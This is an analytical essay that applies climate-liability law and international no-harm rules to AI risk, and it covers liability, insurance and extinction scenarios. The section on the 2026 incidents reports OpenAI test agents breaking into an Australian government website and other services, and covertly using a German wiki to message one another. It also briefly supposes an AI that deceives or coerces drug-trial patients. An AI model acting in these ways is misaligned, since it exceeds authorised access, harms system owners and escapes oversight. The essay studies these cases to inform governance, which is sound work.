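Researchers can then attribute a share of warming to a particular emitter, because warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A company responsible for 55 billion tonnes has therefore warmed the planet by about 0.025°C. That is too little for a thermometer to register, but a model can calculate its effect on the hottest days of the year.

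Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), connected all the steps for 111 of the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. They counted emissions from customers burning the fuel as well as the producers' own. They then ran a simple climate model about 1,000 times with all human emissions, removed one company's emissions, and ran it again. The difference in global temperature was that company's contribution.

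Next they used 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how the extra warming had changed the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then converted the extra heat into lost income, using a statistical formula fitted to past temperatures and economic growth. Hot, poor regions generally lost the largest share of their income.

Callahan and Mankin estimated that extreme heat from the 111 companies' emissions cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's emissions alone had raised the global temperature by about 0.025°C, and they put the resulting losses at $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. In an earlier paper, published in 2022, they calculated that American emissions had cost other countries about $1.9 trillion between 1990 and 2014. That estimate is closer to what a state would need in court, though a judge would also want to know which of those emissions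 the United States had a duty to prevent.

The highest estimate in the Chevron range is four and a half times the lowest, and the economic step is the most open to challenge. The physics linking carbon dioxide to temperature has been tested for more than a century, but the link between a hot week and a country's growth rests on a few decades of economic data, some of it poor. An oil company's lawyers would surely cite a retraction by *Nature*, which had published the Chevron estimates. In December 2025 the journal retracted other researchers' widely used projection of climate damage because faulty figures for Uzbekistan had greatly affected the result.

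Science also cannot determine which party in a supply chain should pay. The same tonne of emissions could be attributed to Chevron, to the driver who burned the petrol, or to the country where the driver lives. If claimants collected from all three, they would be paid three times for one loss. The choice depends on the duties the law imposes, and Callahan and Mankin's method would work with any of the three.

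### A Peruvian farmer's case against RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, used a similar calculation in a national court. He lives in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company that had never run a power station in Peru. He asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, or about €17,000, because researchers had attributed about that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to the company.

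A court in Essen dismissed the case, but an appeal court in Hamm decided to hear evidence and sent judges to Peru to look at the lake. On 28 May 2025 the Hamm court ruled against Lliuya because it considered the danger too small to justify an order. Its expert had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%, and expected any floodwater there to be too shallow to threaten the building.

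Lliuya lost, but the court accepted much of his legal argument. It held that German law lets property owners demand protection against a threatened interference with their property, in principle even from a large emitter on the other side of the world. It rejected RWE's defences that many others had also emitted and that the authorities had licensed its power stations. Pakistani farmers sued RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials in December 2025 over floods that had already happened, so their claim cannot fail as Lliuya's did, on a finding that the risk of a future flood was only 1%.

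Lliuya's claim is most interesting for AI because he sought money to prevent a flood that had not yet occurred. Countries exposed to AI risk would also want money for prevention. Many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome well above 1%, and such an outcome would do far more damage than shallow water in one house. But the court in Hamm relied on a model of a particular lake, slope and street. Survey answers about AI do not connect a particular company to a particular threat, so a German judge would probably give them little weight.

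### The AI incidents of 2026

During internal testing in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, and retrieved some data that was not public. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the site held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers and academics often use, and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The most direct victims were therefore Services Australia, which closed the site and moved the data, and the site's users.

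Australian officials had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions" of past test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it a week after that. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the break-in to OpenAI's discovery and 30 more before the company told the government.

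The July incident at Hugging Face affected more organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described it as an OpenAI test of the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased prototype. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the same agent also got into accounts at four other public services. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and left messages for each other there. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks.

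Hugging Face noticed its intruder but at first misjudged who was behind it. Open Forum's *Running amok* says the company suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. The intruder did come from a frontier laboratory. A government that made the same mistake after an attack on its power grid might sanction the wrong country or do something worse.

OpenAI searched its records and found that its own agent was responsible, so there was no need for the modelling used to attribute climate damage, or to divide the blame among 111 producers. The incidents resemble the Trail smelter case more than global warming, since each had one source and a few identifiable victims. At Trail, though, American farmers could see the smoke, while Australia learned who had entered its website because OpenAI kept records, searched them and sent an email. A less careful developer,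 or one that expected a lawsuit, might not have done any of this.

### Whether the United States could be responsible

OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials directed the test, so its conduct is not legally attributable to the United States. Australia would have to show that the United States had failed to supervise the company with due care, an argument the ICJ accepted for private emitters.

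A claimant would first have to establish that the no-harm rule covers software. The climate opinion concerns harm to the environment. The UN's International Law Commission drafted general articles on dangerous cross-border activities in 2001, and their definition of risk fits AI well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm. But the articles apply only to harm through "physical consequences". An escaped pathogen clearly qualifies, a stolen file does not, and a blackout caused by a hacked computer is a borderline case.

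The Corfu Channel case supports a broader duty, but states disagree about how it applies to computers. Germany, France and the Netherlands say that international law requires a state to act against harmful cyber operations from its territory. Britain and Israel have doubted that states have accepted this as binding. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed only to a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" such use of their territory.

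The size of the harm is another obstacle. Trail required serious injury, and the no-harm rule generally requires significant harm. According to the government, the agent in Australia retrieved data that was not particularly sensitive and that officials have since published. Australia might do better to claim a violation of its sovereignty, but that would also be difficult because states disagree about when entering a government computer without permission violates sovereignty.

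Blame is clearer when an attack is intentional, but lack of intent is no defence under the no-harm rule. The Canadian smelter's damage to trees, for example, was unintentional. The rule therefore suits what the Lowy Institute calls *Hostile acts without intent*. Walton's *Duties Owed* had already applied the duty to prevent and redress cross-border harm to minor state-sponsored cyber attacks, partly because the usual rules leave victims with little recourse. A case involving an agent that no state sponsored is harder because the victim must also prove poor supervision.

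Whether supervision was poor depends on what officials knew. In June 2026 the American government could plausibly have said that it did not expect a test about medicine prices to end in a foreign government's server, but after July it could not. Each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable, and due diligence requires more of states as they learn more.

The delay in telling Australia may be the stronger complaint. Due diligence includes notifying other states, which takes little effort. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state government within 15 days, but it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and it doesn't require developers to tell foreign countries. Washington could easily show that it takes reasonable care by adopting a federal rule that developers who discover their agents have entered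 a system must warn its owner within three days.

Australia can act against OpenAI without using international law. An official inquiry will examine whether the company could face criminal charges, though a conviction looks unlikely. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access requires the offender to intend the access and know it was unauthorised, and the government says that nobody asked the agent to break in. A civil claim would not need intent, but Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for those who develop the models. The government plans an AI safety law for 2027, which could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing, "We are sorry and working to do better." An apology between states can count as reparation, but this one came from a company.

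### Open models and shares in a race

The 2026 incidents all happened during a developer's own tests. Other kinds of AI harm would leave much less evidence of who was responsible.

| Harm | Where the evidence is | Share a court could assign to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agent breaks into a system | The developer's records and the victim's | Nearly all |
| A criminal uses a paid AI service | The developer's account records | Part, with the rest on the criminal |
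| A criminal uses a model anyone can download | Whatever the criminal leaves behind | Disputed, since other models were available |
| Competition makes every developer less careful | Company documents and expert opinion | No agreed method |

A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see how it is used. The user can run it on a private computer, retrain it and delete the records. Even if investigators recover the model and recognise it, they have to ask what would have happened without it. Suppose it raised a group's chance of a successful attack from 2% to 10%. By the formula that climate scientists use for heatwaves, the model accounts for 80% of the risk. But if a rival's free model would have raised the chance to 9%, removing the first model would have lowered the risk by only one percentage point, and its developer could truthfully say that publishing it had made little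 difference.

If every developer can say that another's model may have caused the harm, the victim gets nothing from any of them. American law has faced a similar problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters usually could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A court could divide liability among AI developers by their models' shares of downloads, although the most dangerous model might not be the most popular.

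A race between developers is harder still, because their individual contributions can total more than the risk itself. Suppose one laboratory working alone would take its time and run a 2% risk of catastrophe, while two competing laboratories would cut corners and bring the total to 10%. Removing either laboratory would lower the risk by eight percentage points, so their contributions total 16 points. A court could assign half the liability to each, which might be fair but would not measure what each one caused.

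Emissions have a milder version of this problem. The second degree of warming does more damage than the first, but the tonnes emitted still add up, which gives scientists a starting point. An exposed country complaining about the AI race in general would have no such starting point, so it would have a better chance if it complained about a specific failure, such as a government letting a company train a model without securing it against theft.

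### Precaution and the right to life

All of these claims concern past harm, whereas exposed countries mostly want to prevent harm. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They build the duty from two parts.

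The precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and his colleagues argue that this has become a general principle of international law, so it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty about AI. They also argue that it extends beyond the environment to any threat to human existence. Most experts who worry about extinction from AI claim only that nobody can rule it out, and governments adopted the principle for such situations.

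The second part is the right to life. Human rights law forbids a government to kill people arbitrarily and requires it to protect them from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. Precaution means that this duty to protect applies even if nobody has proved that AI is such a threat. Together, the two parts require states to regulate, but they do not determine how strict the rules must be.

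The legal status of precaution is the weakest point, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that its exact contours are disputed. When the European Union used precaution to defend a ban on hormone-treated beef, the United States replied that it was only an "approach", and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle the matter. In 2011, judges of the law-of-the-sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards precaution becoming binding custom. In 2025, the International Court of Justice still wrote of the "precautionary approach or principle" and listed it as a guide to interpreting other rules, separately from the duty to prevent harm.

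That is less than Druzin and his colleagues need, but it may be enough for a more modest argument. The court also said that precaution helps determine how much care due diligence requires, so precaution can affect a state's obligations without being a separate binding rule. If the no-harm rule covers dangerous AI, a state cannot defend its inaction simply by saying that the science is unsettled.

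A more basic objection is that precaution can justify either slowing AI or not slowing it. A government that slows AI to avoid one uncertain harm may cause another by delaying a cure. The Rio Declaration only partly addresses this by limiting the principle to cost-effective measures. Tests before release easily meet that condition if they cost a few million dollars and the possible harm runs to billions. A ban on all further development would be much harder to defend on this ground alone.

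The main treaty on civil and political rights protects the right to life, but it has gaps in how it binds China and the United States, the two states exposed countries most need it to cover. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but maintains that its obligations do not extend to people outside American territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says that states must also regulate companies whose activities at home foreseeably endanger lives abroad. That would give people in Malawi a claim against the United States, which the American interpretation denies them. Even under the American interpretation, rules that protected people in the United States from an engineered pandemic would protect Malawians as well.

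### An advisory opinion on AI before any catastrophe

The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The United States and China would not have to consent and could not veto the request in the Assembly, and the court can give an opinion even if no one has been harmed. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, and the court answered two years later, although no state had used one since 1945.

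An opinion could settle whether the no-harm rule applies to harm caused through software, and whether a government must supervise private developers as it must supervise private emitters. It could also say what due care requires. The court has already held that a state must assess the likely effects of a factory or canal that might seriously damage its neighbour. If it held the same for a frontier model, a government that let companies release one without any test for dangerous abilities would be in breach even if the model had not yet caused harm.

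The court has made such a finding before. In 2015 it ruled that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without a proper environmental assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did it significant harm. Nicaragua received a declaration but no money. A similar declaration about AI would give opposition parties, journalists and national judges something to cite, much as the climate opinion has.

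But exposed countries would take a risk by asking the ICJ about AI. When the court considered the climate, it had three treaties, thirty years of negotiations and the IPCC's reports, and it based its stringent standard on a danger that nobody seriously disputed. For AI it would have a few voluntary declarations and a UN scientific panel appointed in 2026. The court might say that no clear rule exists yet, and developer countries would quote that for years. When it considered nuclear weapons, the judges split seven to seven on the central question. With the president's casting vote, the court ruled that using them would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

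The Assembly could reduce the danger by asking only what a state must do to assess the risk that AI systems developed on its territory will seriously harm other states, and when it must warn them. Both duties are well established for rivers and factories, and the court could extend them to AI without deciding how likely extinction is. The court took 28 months to answer the climate request, but only seven to answer an urgent request the Assembly made in December 2003 about Israel's wall in the West Bank.

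## Why extinction cannot be compensated

An island state can claim reparation for a flood because there is still a government to bring the claim, a court to hear it and a polluter to pay. None of these would remain if AI killed everyone. Requiring payment can reduce extinction risk only if the payment is made before the event, and lawyers have proposed several ways to arrange that.

### What fails, and how large the bill would be

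Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, interviewed the American law professor who made one of the most detailed proposals for suing AI labs. Extinction is the extreme case of what Weil calls "practically non-compensable" harms. A catastrophe might also leave survivors but no working courts, or leave survivors and courts but cost more than anyone could pay. Weil puts a disaster that kills a million people in this last group, because the damages would bankrupt the developer and no insurer would cover them.

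Extinction also leaves nobody to learn from it. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American regulators tightened many of their rules for reactors, and the loss-and-damage fund followed the floods in Pakistan. People who want rules to prevent extinction have to win support for them before any such disaster has happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 1% and a life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the figure American regulators use. A country of 10 million people then faces an expected loss of $100 billion, more than 200 times what the loss-and-damage fund held in July 2026. For the world's 8 billion people, the expected loss is $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. By comparison, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion,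 and the market values of the largest technology companies in the low trillions.

The sum falls quickly if the risk is smaller. The surveys that give figures of 5% or more are about AI in general, so the risk from any single system should be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

| Chance that one system causes extinction | Expected loss at $1 million a life | Who could pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $8 billion | A large company or its insurers |
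| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | At best, a few of the world's largest companies |
| 1 in 100 | $80 trillion | Nobody |

### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. American courts can award these damages on top of compensation for the plaintiff's losses. Under Weil's proposal, they would do so when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse. Across all such cases, the developer would pay an amount roughly equal to the expected harm from the catastrophic risk it took.

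In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they fall ill and sue. Suppose that training and releasing this system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The company would owe a millionth of the value of humanity, which is $8 billion at $1 million a life. Each plaintiff's share would be

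*S* = *N* × (*Cₚ*/*Cₜ*) × (*Eₚ*/*Eₐ*).

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, *Cₚ* is the plaintiff's own loss and *Cₜ* is the total expected loss of everyone who could sue. *Eₚ* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the extinction risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by a tenth. *Eₐ* is the average of *Eₚ* over all the injuries. If the patients' losses total $40 million, a patient with a $2 million loss and an average connection would receive an extra $400 million. A patient with the same loss but a fifth of the average connection would receive an extra $80 million.

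This would give developers a reason to take small deceptions seriously and leave them to find the remedy, which they can probably do better than a legislature. But the money would go to the patients who sue. The $8 billion includes the value of Malawians' lives, yet Malawians would gain only if the company became more careful.

American law would have to change a good deal first. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional, and the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries would estimate the link to a catastrophe erratically, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

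The proposal also depends on near misses. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that it would not work for dangers that give no warning. Developers might even learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. The formula partly guards against this, because a company that halves its small accidents still owes the whole of *N*. But if it eliminates them, nobody can sue and it owes nothing.

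Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how bankruptcy weakens a developer's incentive to choose a safer release. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. If the developer must pay for any harm regardless of fault, it loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan would keep the ordinary rule of negligence, under which a careful developer has some chance of escaping liability. Weil prefers liability without fault because victims would struggle to prove what a careful developer should have done. The choice between these rules makes no difference after an extinction, because there would be no courts to apply either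 one.

A developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may also take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. Liability discourages searches like the one in which OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in in Australia, and under Weil's scheme such a search could cost a company billions. Ramakrishnan suggests extra penalties for developers that fail to investigate, but doubts that these penalties would be enough.

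Exposed countries may also struggle to collect damages. Weil points out that a court's judgment is hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt, and that developers may move to countries with weak liability rules. A Malawian court could award victims billions against a Californian company, and they might collect almost nothing. Treaties between states to enforce each other's judgments would help, but governments are often immune from such claims, so liability would do little if a state took over its AI laboratories.

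### Insurance and bonds

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer would then have to convince an insurer that its system was safe, which would help if its own executives thought the danger wasn't real. But Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, enough to compensate for about a thousand deaths at the value placed on a life in the United States. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout puts the limit at $20 billion, even for a company with several policies.

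Insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never receive a claim for it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes extending compulsory cover to harm from events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses" but did not. Trout hopes that the precautions insurers demand against a $10 billion accident would also make extinction less likely.

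In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make most AI systems much safer, citing the record of cyber insurers. Cyber insurers have had poor data on attacks and have judged customers largely by questionnaire. They usually set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improved its defences saved little. The surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

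Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think insurers can do better by testing AI systems directly. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so some optimism is to be expected. Even so, the group considers losses above about $50 billion almost uninsurable on the private market. To cover such losses, it suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government guarantees and catastrophe bonds.

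Buyers of a catastrophe bond, like those of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, lose money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money, so victims can collect even if the AI developer is bankrupt. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that very large AI incidents could lead to a market in such bonds. These bonds could compensate victims of a cyberattack. But an investor who would die with everyone else loses nothing by promising to pay after extinction. Investors would sell that promise for almost nothing, and the low price might then be mistaken for evidence that AI was safe.

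A bond could instead depend on the developer's conduct. American coal companies must provide money or a guarantee before they open a surface mine, and they forfeit it if they do not restore the land. An AI developer could forfeit a deposit for skipping a safety test or hiding the result, and the money could go to exposed countries while their people were still alive to use it. But an inspector would have to detect the breach, and a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions might be willing to lose a $5 billion deposit.

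### A charge on risk

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that governments charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger. By contrast, the American government once charged reactor owners for its guarantee according to the size of the plant, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. To encourage honest estimates, governments would pay experts a bonus for any answer that proved more common than the group had predicted. If the experts expected 5% of their colleagues to name a risk of one in 10,000 and 10% did so, everyone who named it would earn the bonus.

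Trout describes the scheme as insurance but acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay after extinction. For that risk, the fee is in effect a tax that would help fund safety research. The developer's own government would probably keep the money, although about 96% of the people endangered by an American system would live abroad.

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax but is less keen on taxing AI, because there is no unit for measuring its danger like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Weil adds that if officials could measure a model's risk before release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

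Charging a developer a fee equal to the expected loss is useful only when the risk of extinction is very small. For a one-in-a-million risk, the fee would be $8 billion, which a large developer could pay. At one in a hundred, it would be $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

### When the developers would die too

Climate change harms rich emitters too, but they can protect themselves from much of it. The Netherlands can raise its dykes, Texans can run their air conditioning, and a few cold countries may even get longer growing seasons. Nobody could protect themselves from extinction, so an executive in San Francisco who released an AI system that caused it would die along with everyone in Malawi.

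Some people might conclude that the gamble is fair because the people taking it share the danger. The argument has some force, since passengers trust a pilot partly because the pilot is on the plane. Shared danger also gives exposed countries such as Malawi an advantage that island states such as Tuvalu lacked, because they can appeal to Americans' concern for their own safety.

An executive who worries only about dying is considering just one of the 8 billion lives at risk. Weil told Filan that extinction is "orders of magnitude less bad" for a company than for the world. In Weil's example, a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The executive's risk of dying is about the same as from driving a few hundred kilometres. If each life is valued at $10 million, the world's expected loss is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected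 profit of $50 billion. At $1 million a life, the expected loss is $8 billion and the bet looks good, unless one also counts future generations, as Weil does.

Shared danger also restrains only people who believe in it. If ten developers honestly estimate the risk of the same design and reach different answers, the one with the lowest estimate will release it first, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

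A bus driver who overtakes on a blind bend risks his own life as well as his passengers', but few passengers would call that fair. The driver earns the bonus for arriving early, has the best view of the road and is the only one who can brake. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position. They and their shareholders receive most of the profits, and they see test results that outsiders do not. Most Americans are in the passengers' position too, although they can vote for a government that has the power to stop the developers.

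Even the losses from extinction are less equal than they look. The typical Malawian is about 18 and the typical American about 39, so the typical Malawian would lose more years of life, despite Malawi's lower life expectancy. An ageing investor who hopes AI will cure the diseases of old age might accept a risk that would be foolish for a teenager to take.

Developers could make the gamble fairer by sharing profits and publishing their test results. The power to stop development matters more, because a country that had it could refuse to let the work continue until developers did both. Without that power, exposed countries depend on the developers' goodwill, no matter how much the developers fear for themselves.

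### What money can replace for a lost island

Of the losses climate change threatens, a small island state's loss of its land comes closest to being final. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and 26 square kilometres of land. If the sea makes it uninhabitable, money could pay for houses elsewhere, and Tuvalu may still legally exist as a state. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of its defining elements, such as its territory.

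Under a treaty in force since 2024, Australia recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state regardless of sea-level rise, and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia. In return, Australia gained a say over Tuvalu's security agreements with other countries. More than four-fifths of the population, counting applicants' family members, entered the first visa ballot in 2025. That suggests they want the option to leave, but not necessarily that they consider it a fair exchange for their country.

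Two Pacific peoples have already had to consider such an exchange because of phosphate mining. Under British rule, mining ruined much of Banaba, which now belongs to Kiribati. In 1945 the colonial government moved most Banabans to Rabi, a larger and greener island in Fiji that it had bought with their phosphate royalties. Even so, the Banabans sued in London in the 1970s over the damage to Banaba, and their community on Rabi still has a seat in Kiribati's parliament. Mining also stripped much of Nauru. In 1964 Nauruans turned down an island off Queensland because Australia would not give them sovereignty over it. They became independent in 1968, and in 1993 Australia agreed to pay A$107 million for the damage.

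Nauruans evidently valued self-government more than a better island. They were also alive, so they could refuse the offer and negotiate a different settlement nearly thirty years later. Compensation for a lost homeland is inadequate, but it still helps people who have to build a life somewhere else.

AI could also take away self-government without killing everyone, for example if systems outside human control ran the world's economies and armies. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil groups "enslavement by misaligned AI" with extinction because no lawsuit could follow either event. The survivors would have lost something like what Tuvaluans fear losing, but they would have no equivalent of Australia to move to and no court to recognise their state.

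### Catastrophes with survivors

Many AI catastrophes would leave most people alive and, unlike extinction, would endanger some countries more than others. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Malawi entered the pandemic with about 25 intensive-care beds for some 19 million people. If someone used AI to engineer a pathogen and released it, the country that had developed the AI would probably have vaccines well before Malawi did.

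Economic damage could spread in a similar way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which delayed construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it caused a slump and insurers withdrew again. Countries that depend on exports and foreign loans would have little protection from the slump, even if the disaster happened in New York.

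Poorer countries would not always suffer most. A failure of electronic payments might paralyse Sweden but hardly affect a Malawian village that trades in cash. Covid-19 was also far deadlier for old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. But rich countries can usually borrow and rebuild sooner, so the same damage tends to last longer in poor ones.

The climate model is much more useful for disasters that humanity survives, because there are victims to compensate and investigators can look for the cause. At $1 million a life, an outbreak that killed 10,000 people in one country would cost $10 billion, which insurance could cover. If it killed 1% of the world's population, the loss would be $80 trillion, the same as the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction. No fund could pay that either, but the surviving 99% could hold an inquiry, change the rules and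 help the bereaved. Extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed, and the $80 trillion does not include that loss.

### Prevention, consent and veto

In 1972 the lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law protects what people have. Under a liability rule, others may damage it if they pay its value afterwards. Under a property rule, they need the owner's agreement first. Courts often prefer to forbid an act in advance when money would be a poor remedy, for example when a builder wants to demolish someone else's historic house. A liability rule can work for a hacked bank, but nobody can pay after extinction, so the rule would let AI developers take that risk for free.

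That leaves safety rules and permission before release as the main protection. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung reached a similar conclusion in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) because damages cannot deter a harm larger than the company's worth. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), mainly because lawsuits make developers answer for the risks they create for others. But Weil also told Filan that no policy short of banning some systems outright would prevent a disaster from a system that had looked safe given everything anyone could know. If that is right, even careful testing leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

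Existing rules barely cover that decision. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* found in 2025 that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, directly addressed extinction.

A property rule would in principle require everyone's consent, but a veto for each government would block almost everything. If each of 190 governments had a 1% chance of refusing a system that was in fact safe and useful, the chance that at least one would refuse is

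1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%.

Some would refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

A shared veto would be less open to abuse. States could require permission only for systems above an agreed level of danger, and a third of exposed countries, acting together, could withhold it. These countries would need to see the test results and vote before training as well as before release, because a system can escape during tests. Wrongly refusing a system would do harm, including deaths that a new medicine might have prevented, but governments could reconsider a refusal when better evidence arrived. The United States and China would have to accept such a veto for it to bind their companies, and neither has offered exposed countries anything close to it.

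## A few AI developers compared with millions of emitters

Exposed countries could demand a vote on dangerous AI systems only because so few companies can build them. Nobody could hold a vote on every coal plant, cement kiln and herd of cattle. A handful of sources is easier to inspect and control than millions, but also easier for one or two governments to protect. For AI, some older agreements about ozone, nuclear tests and satellites may therefore be more useful models than the climate treaties.

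### Total effort and the weakest participant

In his economics book *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Aggregate-effort problems depend on what all states do together, while weakest-link problems depend on "the states that contribute the least". Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem, because a tonne of emissions cut in Poland offsets an extra tonne emitted in Peru.

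Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If vaccinators had failed there, the virus could have spread back to countries that had been free of it for decades. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

A table from the research group AI Impacts (2016) includes two more of Barrett's types. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, since one country can do it for everyone. Nuclear non-proliferation takes mutual restraint, which is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to keep a deterrent.

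AI shares features with all these types. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control AI systems and published it, every country would benefit. Preventing the most dangerous systems from being built would take mutual restraint. Handling existing systems carefully seems more like eradicating smallpox, because one careless developer could undo the work of all the others. But the weakest participant in AI may be a rich company in a powerful country, and foreign aid would do little to make it more careful.

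### Five developers with a 2% risk each

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, and the risks are independent, so an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Stopping one developer lowers the chance to 7.8%. Stopping four leaves 2%.

In this example, AI risk resembles climate change more than smallpox. Small independent risks nearly add up, as emissions do, so stopping one of the five developers removes 19% of the risk, while stopping one of five equal emitters would remove 20% of the emissions. Safety depends mainly on the weakest participant only when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. The small number of developers still matters, because a decision about one company could remove almost a fifth of the danger, and no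 decision about one oil company could reduce climate risk by that much.

In practice, stopping a company might not remove its share of the risk. Its engineers, investors and customers would go elsewhere, and if an equally careless company replaced it, the total would return to 9.6%. Even without a new company, the total would return to 9.6% if the four remaining developers hurried to win the lost customers and their individual risks rose from 2% to 2.5%.

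The developers' risks may also be linked, since they train their systems in similar ways and hire each other's staff. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw shared by all their systems causes a catastrophe, and each developer adds a separate 1% risk. Each still carries a risk of about 2%, but the five together carry only 5.9%, and stopping one lowers this to 4.9%. If the whole 2% came from the shared flaw, stopping four developers would not reduce the risk, but fixing the flaw would eliminate it.

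Stopping one developer reduces risk more when developers are racing, because the others then hurry less. Suppose each of five competitors runs a 2% risk, but each would run only 1.5% if there were four. Stopping one then cuts the total risk from 9.6% to 5.9%.

| Assumption | Five developers | Four | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 9.6% | 7.8% | 2% |
| A similar company replaces each one that stops | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
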